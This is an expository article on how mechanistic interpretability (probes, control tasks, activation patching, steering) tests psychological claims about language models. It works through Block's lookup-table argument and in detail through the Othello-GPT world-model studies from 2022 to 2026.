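# Cases where model internals have settled psychological claims about language models

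## What behaviour leaves open and how internal evidence is gathered

A large language model is a neural network, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text one short piece at a time. People describe these models in words that first applied to minds, saying that a model believes Paris is in France, plans a rhyme, reasons through a sum or knows when it is guessing. Each of these is a psychological claim, meaning that the speaker attributes to the model the kind of state or process that the word names in people.

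The usual evidence for a psychological claim about a language model is what the model writes. Since 2022 researchers have also looked inside the networks, where they can inspect and change every number that leads to an output. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers wanted to know whether a network trained on moves of the board game Othello keeps track of the board, whether language models represent statements as true or false, whether a model picks a rhyme before it writes the line, whether it takes reasoning steps it doesn't write down, and whether it reports its own states accurately.

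### The same answers from different processes

Imagine two programs that add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums, and the other adds the units, carries if necessary, and adds the tens. Both give the same answers throughout that range, so somebody who sees only those answers cannot tell whether a given program calculates the sums. A question outside the range, such as 140 + 275, would help because the table has no entry for it. But the tester has to know where the table stops, and nobody knows exactly where a language model's training stops covering the test questions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that test questions leak into training text, and that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations, one robust and the other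 a brittle shortcut.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme lookup table. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's lines are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores it on tape. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply from the questioner, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

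Block claims only that at least one sort of internal process disqualifies a system from being intelligent, and he grants that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be as intelligent as we are. An obvious objection is that his counterexample could never be built, since an hour's talk allows something like 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a behavioural definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. If the definition's defender adds that the answers must come without a combinatorially explosive search, Block replies that this sets a condition on internal processing and so concedes his point.

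On the opposing view, belief and understanding consist in patterns of behaviour. Gilbert Ryle treated mental terms as names for dispositions, like brittleness. To call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name a further state that causes the breaking. Michael Dummett thought that a robot which behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker would have as good a claim as a human being to know the language, however different its mechanism. Daniel Dennett, whose version is probably the best known in discussions of AI, held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and that there is no deeper fact to uncover. If that is right, examining a model's internals could show how its beliefs come about, but could not show that it lacks beliefs if it consistently behaves as though it has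 them.

This objection is stronger for some words than for others. "Believes" may well name a pattern in what a system does. But "chose the rhyme before writing the line" describes the order of events, and "works the sum out" excludes using the table by definition, so no list of answers, however long, amounts to either fact. A follower of Dennett can also accept a practical reason to look inside the program. A disposition covers what a system would do in untested situations, and testers only ever have a sample, so finding the table inside the program is a very good reason to expect it to fail at 140 + 275.

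### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and the list that the network computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and uses lists of 768 numbers.

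Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head turns every activation into three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the others and converts the results into weights:

weights = softmax(query · key / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values, weighted by those numbers, and writes the result at the given token. In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The other part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately. It expands the activation into a longer list (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number,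 and compresses the result back to 768. Barez and colleagues say roughly that attention routes and combines information across the text, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running sum at each token position, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for a layer is

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

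After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Any information the model carries forward that is not in the text must therefore be in its activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across many numbers that can be strongly or weakly present. Researchers use the term "feature" for a direction or single unit that responds to one recognisable concept.

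### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose a small network has learnt to add, and a researcher wants to know whether it keeps track of the carry. She runs it on a few thousand sums, saves the activation at the equals sign each time, and labels each activation by whether the units column carries. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the products. Training adjusts the weights until the total is usually positive for sums with a carry and negative for the rest. She then measures the probe's accuracy on sums she held back from training.

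Say the activation has only three numbers, and training has ended with the weights 1.0, 0.5 and −2.0 and a constant of 0.3. For 27 + 15, which carries, the activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the total is

(1.0 × 2.0) + (0.5 × −1.0) + (−2.0 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.8

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), turns a total of 0.8 into a 0.69 probability of a carry. For 21 + 15, with the activation (0.2, 1.0, 1.0), the total is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27. For a property with many possible values, such as the word that will end a line of verse, the probe has one row of weights for each value and a softmax at the end. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses this form.

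Such a probe, trained on the memory of the table program, would be right about the carry every time, even though the program never computes one. The memory has to hold the question, so it contains the units digits 7 and 5. The probe can work out the carry from these itself with a weighted sum, by adding the two digits, subtracting 9.5 and checking whether the result is positive.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to check whether a probe is learning a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. The paper tests probes that sort words into 45 parts of speech using the internal representations of ELMo, a language model with an older design than the transformer. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. No fact about language determines these tags, so a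 probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task, and its result was much better evidence about ELMo.

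The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Dropout, the standard remedy for over-flexible probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

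Researchers still use control tasks, though some dispute what they measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which prompts the language model itself for the answer, got 74.48% of the random tags right. This made it the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A control also has to test for the particular shortcut that concerns the researcher. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe that relied on position alone would do no better on the real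 labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 of the main probes still beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Still, a control task would not reveal that the table program does not use the carry that the probe reads. A weighted sum of two digits cannot fit random labels, so the probe would look highly selective anyway. A selective probe is good evidence that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but it does not show whether the network uses it. For example, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models of three families, but replacing those activations redirected the rhyme in only one of the models they tried, Gemma-3-27B.

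### Changing activations

To find out what a network uses, researchers change an activation and watch the output. In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the same network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of some component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers repeat this over many layers and token positions to find where a swap has an effect.

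Patching distinguishes the two adding programs. Copying the carry from 21 + 15, which is 0, into the column adder's run on 27 + 15 makes it print 32, exactly the error that losing the carry would produce. The table program has no carry to replace. The closest equivalent is to overwrite the digits the probe used, and replacing 27 with 21 in memory makes the program print 36, the correct sum of 21 and 15. In a good patching experiment, the hypothesis predicts a particular changed output that its rivals do not.

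Steering does without a second run. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activation, or turns a feature up or down. One common recipe takes the average activation over examples with a property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and adds some multiple of the difference:

steered activation = activation + α × (average with − average without)

If the two activations in the probe example are used as the averages, the difference is (1.8, −2.0, −0.5). Adding it once to the activation for 21 + 15 gives the activation for 27 + 15, which the network also reaches on its own. Adding it five times gives (9.2, −9.0, −1.5), which may be unlike any activation a sum produces.

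### Right answers by the wrong route

That last case is a general worry about interventions. Makelov and colleagues built a very small network to show how an intervention can succeed for a bad reason. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so it returns x. Only the third hidden value contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is multiplied by 0, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1, along a direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output we would get by replacing the third value with 5, but the patch never changed that value. Instead, it used the difference between the inputs in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to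 change the second, which does.

They then found what they take to be the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the correct answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), an optimisation method, to look for a single direction in one MLP layer that would shift the model towards the wrong name. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the entire layer had no such effect. Once they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a cut of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after, so the check can also support a finding.

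Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They calculate that even the genuine third value in the toy network fails the proposed test, because the patch from 5 into 1 yields 1.8 once its disconnected part is removed. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in the MLP layers flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The calculation does show that the test is a poor way to define a bad direction. The low flip rate is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 spreads this job over several components, and shifting half the preference is a large effect for one direction in one layer. Neither side disputes the arithmetic showing that a patch can activate a dormant path.

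*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions routinely push activations outside the range that the network produces naturally. Some experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues call the departure harmless where later layers ignore it, and pernicious where it activates pathways that are otherwise silent. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions depended on one, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The distance between patched and natural activations did not reliably identify the interventions that used a planted pathway. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the successes that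 did so. DAS tended to select the planted pathways. On the same task, where these pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on them.

The figures for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one search on subject–verb agreement, which Liu and Chen had deliberately barred from using the obvious directions. Their detector is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, so it may miss some cases. On this evidence, an optimised direction or a very large steering vector deserves more suspicion than a plain swap of whole activations.

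Interventions can also miss relevant parts of a network. Some networks have backup components that become active only when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one seem unimportant. A direction that changes a model's behaviour may also be one of several that represent the same concept, as Barez and colleagues caution about findings on when models refuse requests.

### Levels of evidence and four questions

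*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, has useful names for the kinds of evidence these methods yield. It explains them with a story that psychologists tell children. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is away somebody moves it to the green one. Behavioural evidence comes from asking the model where Maxi will look. The model may answer correctly because it tracks his belief or because its training text contained a copy of the test. Representational evidence comes from checking whether a probe can read off where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it is. Mechanistic evidence comes from changing the encoded belief from blue to green and seeing whether the model now says Maxi will look in the green cupboard.

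Mechanistic evidence supports the strongest claims, but van Duijn and colleagues call it "currently scarce". In their overview of the literature, behavioural evidence dominates for every capacity they consider, from understanding language to consciousness. Internal evidence is strongest for models of a situation, but only in limited domains such as game boards. It is mostly absent for language models that act as agents, with tools and memory. One reason for the scarcity is that outside researchers need access to a model's weights, which restricts most studies to small models and narrow tasks. When developers study their own largest models, others have trouble repeating the work.

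If a clean intervention that changes an encoded location also changes the model's answer, the model uses that location. This doesn't establish that the location represents Maxi's *belief*. A representation of his belief should also, for example, change when Maxi peeks into the cupboard and stay the same when only the reader learns something.

A psychological claim about a model raises four questions. Is the information present? Does the model use it? Does it play the role that the psychological word requires? Does the result hold beyond the models and prompts tested? Probes with suitable controls give evidence about whether the information is present, and patching and steering give evidence about whether the model uses it. Deciding whether it plays the required role takes argument about the word as well as experiments, and a follower of Block and a follower of Dennett may still disagree on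 this even with all the data. Only repeating the experiments on other models and prompts can show that the result holds more broadly.

We call a claim settled when it names its models and tasks, the evidence answers the questions of presence, use and role, and no plausible rival explanation fits that evidence. A settled claim can be narrow. For example, the claim that the column adder carries when it adds numbers below 100 is settled once patching the carry changes the answer from 42 to 32, regardless of what other programs do.

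## 2022–2023: A network trained on Othello moves is found to track the board

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, without access to the things the text describes. In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed over how much a network could learn this way. Some thought it could learn only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between tokens that doesn't reflect the process that produced them. Others suspected that a network sometimes predicts a sequence best by representing the situation that produces it. Researchers call such a representation a world model.

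Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued from first principles that a model trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. By "form" they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to predict their replies from the patterns in their messages. It could replace one of them in small talk. But if an islander wrote that a bear was chasing her and asked how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus could not give a useful answer, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. Another example, closer to the later Othello work, is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program's inputs and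 outputs. They argue that it could not run a program, since its training data contain nothing about execution.

They allowed that a network might learn grammar-like structure, and even an incomplete reflection of meaning, from form alone. How much a network can learn this way is an empirical question. Ordinary text is poorly suited to answering it because nobody can write down the exact situation a paragraph describes. Board games are better suited because the moves completely determine the position.

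Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer with the design of GPT-2 small on the move lists of 200,000 chess games. Their notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches, so a prompt that stops after the first square tests whether the model has tracked the board. After "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", the model has to complete a move by the bishop on f1, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model was not tracking which piece stood on f1. The test used 1,000 positions, 51 to 100 moves into games not used in training. The model picked a legal square 97.7% of the time for the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could have moved. A model trained on only 15,000 games scored 74.0% and 65.5%.

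This is good behavioural evidence that the model tracks the pieces. But Toshniwal and colleagues chose a notation that let them test the model with prompts alone, and they did not look for the board inside the network. A model with enough rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which might have scored just as well.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did examine a network's internals in *Emergent World Representations*. They used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all the trapped discs change colour.

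It is hard to tell the board position from a list of Othello moves, because a move can flip discs already on the board. In a game that opens E3, D3, C4, Black's first move flips the white disc on E4. White's D3 then flips D4 from black to white, and Black's C4 flips it back. The transcript lists only the moves, so working out whose disc is on D4 requires following the captures.

Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer with activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of legal but otherwise random play. They never showed it a board or told it the rules. Its tokens started as random lists of numbers, so at first it had no information that C4 is next to D4.

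In games it had not seen, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new network on 20 million games that did not open with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised sequences cannot explain the performance. The network might still have relied on statistical shortcuts that work just as well after a C5 opening, and its moves alone could not rule that out.

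### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's activation at the latest move to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on a network with random weights, which still passes on some information about the moves. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% at every layer of the trained network, not much better than the 27–29% on the random one. Nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer, got about 26% wrong on the random network, but their error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer of the trained one.

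The gap between 26% and 1.7% is strong evidence that training had put information about the board into the activations, but it was less clear what that information was. A nonlinear probe can do some computing itself, and van Duijn and colleagues raise the possibility that the probe rather than the network computed the board state. The random baseline does not exclude this, since training might only have given the probe more useful inputs. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, in an essentially nonlinear form.

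### Changing one square

They then edited the representation to test whether the network used it. Their illustration flips E6 from white to black mid-game, but the opening above gives a simpler example. After E3 and D3, white has discs on D3, D4 and D5, black has discs on E3, E4 and E5, and black can play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If D4 were black instead, C4 would no longer trap anything, but D2 would trap the disc on D3, and D6 would trap the one on D5. The legal moves would then be C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6. If the network predicts moves from a record of the board, changing D4 in that record should change its predictions in the same way.

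The method runs the training of a probe in reverse. Normally the activations stay fixed, and training adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the board. Here the weights stay fixed, and the activation x changes until the probe's answers match the desired board B′. Each small step follows the rule

x′ = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's output, the loss L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Say the probe at first gives D4 a 0.04 probability of being black. The loss for that square is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. The derivative tells how a small change in each of the 512 numbers would affect the loss, and the step moves every number in the direction that lowers it. Once the probe gives black a probability of 0.95, the loss is down to 0.05.

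Editing one layer is not enough, because the next layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still carry the old board, and can undo the change. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a disc they had flipped on C4 was back to its old colour a layer later. They therefore edited the activation after layer 4, ran the next layer, edited its output as well, and repeated this through layer 8. In the C4 example, the flip held after the later edits. Starting earlier worked less well, probably because the shallow layers did not represent the board reliably, and starting much later left the network too little computation to work out new moves.

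To score an edit, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. In the D4 example, the five old moves would score three errors, because they wrongly include C4 and omit D2 and D6. Across 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play, the predictions from before the edit averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board, and those from after it averaged 0.12.

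They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The edited D4 board is one of them, because white must have just played D3, and if D4 is still black, that move captured nothing, which the rules forbid. These positions are a harder test. When a board can arise in play, the edit could merely put the network in the state it would be in after reading a sequence of moves that leads there. An impossible board has no such sequence, so the network's predictions cannot come from statistics about what usually follows. The average error still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

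An intervention optimised by gradient descent through a flexible probe can succeed through a path the network does not normally use. Here, though, the later layers had to turn each edited board into a whole set of correct moves, and an accidental path seems unlikely to do that for a thousand different impossible boards.

Li and colleagues also flipped the discs on a board one at a time and recorded how each flip changed the probability of the network's top move. The squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal, which held the trapped discs and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if expert moves depend on more than legality.

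### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, believed the result but thought the tools were suspiciously powerful. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, his account of about 20 hours' work on the network, he explains that researchers who understand a representation should be able to read and change it by simple means. He began with individual neurons and noticed that some fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

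The network encoded each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. This suits its task, because it has to predict both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

It also explains why the first linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" therefore needs a weighted sum

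a × m + b × t + c

that is positive when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Adding the two sums that should be positive gives 2c, so c must be positive. Adding the two that should be negative also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights works. A hidden layer can combine m and t in the required way, and Nanda's guess is that the successful nonlinear probes did this. A linear probe could still separate occupied squares from empty ones and then guess the colour. With about 53% of squares empty, that strategy would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear probes had in fact scored between 74% and 80%.

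Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for the best nonlinear probe for colours. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reported the same pattern in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, using an 8-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes, which differ only in their labels.

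| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

With the right labels, editing the board takes one addition per layer:

x′ = x + α × (direction for the new state of the square)

In the D4 example black is to move, so turning D4 black means adding the "mine" direction for D4. On white's turn, the same change would require the "yours" direction. Over 1,000 test cases, Nanda and colleagues used this method to reduce the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, and the network then predicted moves for a board without that disc. The network does not seem to hold a second copy of the board in another linear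 code. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels.

Experts had disagreed about the outcome beforehand. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Li and colleagues had chosen the labels that a spectator would use, and Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Doing so can produce a false negative. If Li and colleagues had stopped after their linear probes, they would have reported that training added very little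 information about the board, even though a linear probe with different labels could read nearly all of it.

### What was known by the end of 2023

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the two Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models. The studies left little doubt that Othello-GPT encoded the board in its activations and used it to predict moves. Linear probes could read the board from the activations almost perfectly, and editing the encoded board by two methods changed the predicted moves as the rules require.

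However, a network can represent the board without using that representation to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained a series of smaller networks, the smallest of which had a single layer and a single attention head and still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones, but editing the board representation in one-layer networks did not change the predicted moves to match. Such edits did work in a network with four layers and one head. In the 8-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although the probes were most accurate in those last two layers.

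The board also did not explain everything the full-size network did. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the right board. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut that does not need the whole position. It still used the board in this phase, because edits to the board cut the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

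By the end of 2023, experiments had settled that Othello-GPT tracks the board, in the sense that it keeps a record of the position that follows the captures and helps determine the moves it predicts. Understanding the game requires more. In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that listens to games through a window and begins to call out legal moves. The players find that it has laid out the position in birdseed, and when they rearrange the seeds, its next call is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but he declines to say whether it understands anything. The experiments refute the view that training on sequences can only ever produce a list of correlations, but not Bender and Koller's weaker thesis about meaning, since nothing in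 the network links "E3" to a place on a physical board. It was still unknown whether the network derived its moves from the board using Othello's general rules or a large collection of local ones.

The evidence on other models was limited. The code appeared in networks of several sizes, but all of them had learned from random Othello games. In the network trained on championship games, even the nonlinear probes never got below 9.4% error. Nobody had yet shown anything comparable for a model trained on ordinary text, and Nanda cautioned against assuming it. Othello-GPT only has to predict legal moves, and the board is all it needs for that, so it can devote roughly 128 of its 512 dimensions to the position, two for each square. A language model has far more to represent, and he expected it to build a world model only where the improvement in prediction justified the capacity used, and otherwise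 to rely on heuristics that need less capacity.

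## 2024–2026: Whether the tracked board amounts to a model of the game

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the list of moves, and then the legal moves from the board. The experiments up to 2023 did not show how it does either. A short program could do both with one rule about trapping discs in a line, applied in eight directions from any square. People who say that a system has a model of a game often mean something like that program, rather than a long list of facts about particular squares.

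### A bag of heuristics

In the summer of 2024, interpretability researchers tried to reverse-engineer both jobs. Their best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

They had the most success with the second job. A move is legal if it completes one of a fixed set of patterns. A1, for example, is legal if B1 is "yours" and C1 is "mine", or if B1 and C1 are "yours" and D1 is "mine", and so on. This corner square has 18 such patterns, six in each of three directions, and the whole board has 1,036. The group looked for MLP neurons that fire when a particular pattern is present. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the pattern's occurrences on which it fires, and equals 1 only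 if both are perfect. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 across all neurons raised the coverage to 90.6%.

Switching off the pattern neurons had much less effect than their F1 scores might suggest. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to make legal moves less likely, perhaps because the network has to spread its probability evenly among them. The F1 scores are strong evidence that the information is present, but the small effects are weaker evidence about how much each neuron contributes.

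For the first job, the group traced one rule. If the last move was A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the first two layers push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct if A4 captured discs along the row, because they now belong to the player who has just moved. But A4 may have captured down the column instead and left B4 and C4 unchanged. The rule still fires, so the network assigns a disc to the wrong player until later layers correct it. The network's estimates for many squares rose and fell like this from layer to layer, as one would expect if it were adding up rules that are usually but not always right. Some other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

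### Local checks and general rules

Some readers replied that almost any fast parallel solution would look like this. A neat program could find legal moves by looping over the squares and directions, but a processor running it would perform a long series of local checks. If those checks all ran at once, they would no longer have an order that revealed the loops.

A second argument concerns the first job, computing the board. A person would update the board after every move, in up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. At each layer, the network can use only what it had computed for that move and earlier ones by the layer below. If it completes the board for move 29 at layer 5, it can't use that board to complete the one for move 30 at the same layer. It therefore has to work from unfinished versions of earlier boards, so it makes sense for it to use rules that are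 probably right.

The reply is convincing about legal moves. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a full set of pattern detectors joined by "or" is Othello's legality rule, written out at length. The reply is less convincing about the board, because the A4 rule leaves out a condition that the capture rule would require, even when applied to one row. The argument about layers explains why the network might need such approximations, but it also implies that they are approximations.

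*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* offers a larger sample of these rules, which helps show how typical they are. Its method trains a small decision tree for each neuron to predict the neuron's activation from at most four successive questions about the board, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees' predictions left the network's moves mostly legal, while removing the neurons sharply reduced performance.

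The paper also tests whether neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, it picks two patterns that make the move legal, such as one on a diagonal and one in a row, and switches off the neurons whose trees respond to the first. If the trees are right, the move's probability should fall when the first pattern makes it legal, but not when the second does. On the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points with the first pattern and 3.1 with the second. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% and 0.76% of cases respectively. The neurons are therefore quite specific, but the network could usually still find the move without them, so it must have other ways to do so. The trees would also miss longer rules and any process that isn't local, such as the circuits other researchers have found that carry changes of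 ownership from move to move.

One reader of the 2024 study suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, as "do this for every square and direction" would generate the checks in the neat program. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found some structure of this kind in how the network stores the board. The linear probes of 2023 used 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee and colleagues replaced them with one vector per square, one vector for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a shared map that combines the two. The new probe was still 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters, and edits made through it changed the predicted moves correctly. Its square vectors also reflected the rows and columns of the board. But it needed 52 numbers to tell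 64 squares apart, only a modest saving, and the network could still use a disorderly set of rules to compute the board it stores this way.

### Testing whether the model is coherent

Another approach tests whether the network behaves as though it tracked one consistent board, without examining the mechanism. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two such tests on a classic theorem about formal languages. For example, in a small game, players drop discs into two columns that hold three discs each, and a transcript lists the columns they chose. The openings 1, 2 and 2, 1 lead to the same board, so a coherent model must allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression.

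The openings 1, 1 and 1, 2 lead to different boards, and a coherent model must treat them differently at some point, a requirement called distinction. The same next moves are legal on both boards, because both columns still have room. But playing 1, 1 again is legal only after the second opening, because after the first it would put a fourth disc in column 1. A model that always allowed both columns would pass the compression test and fail the distinction test. In a version with seven columns of 1,000 rows, always allowing every column would give a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, although this strategy uses no information about the board. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weaker evidence of a model of the game than it seems.

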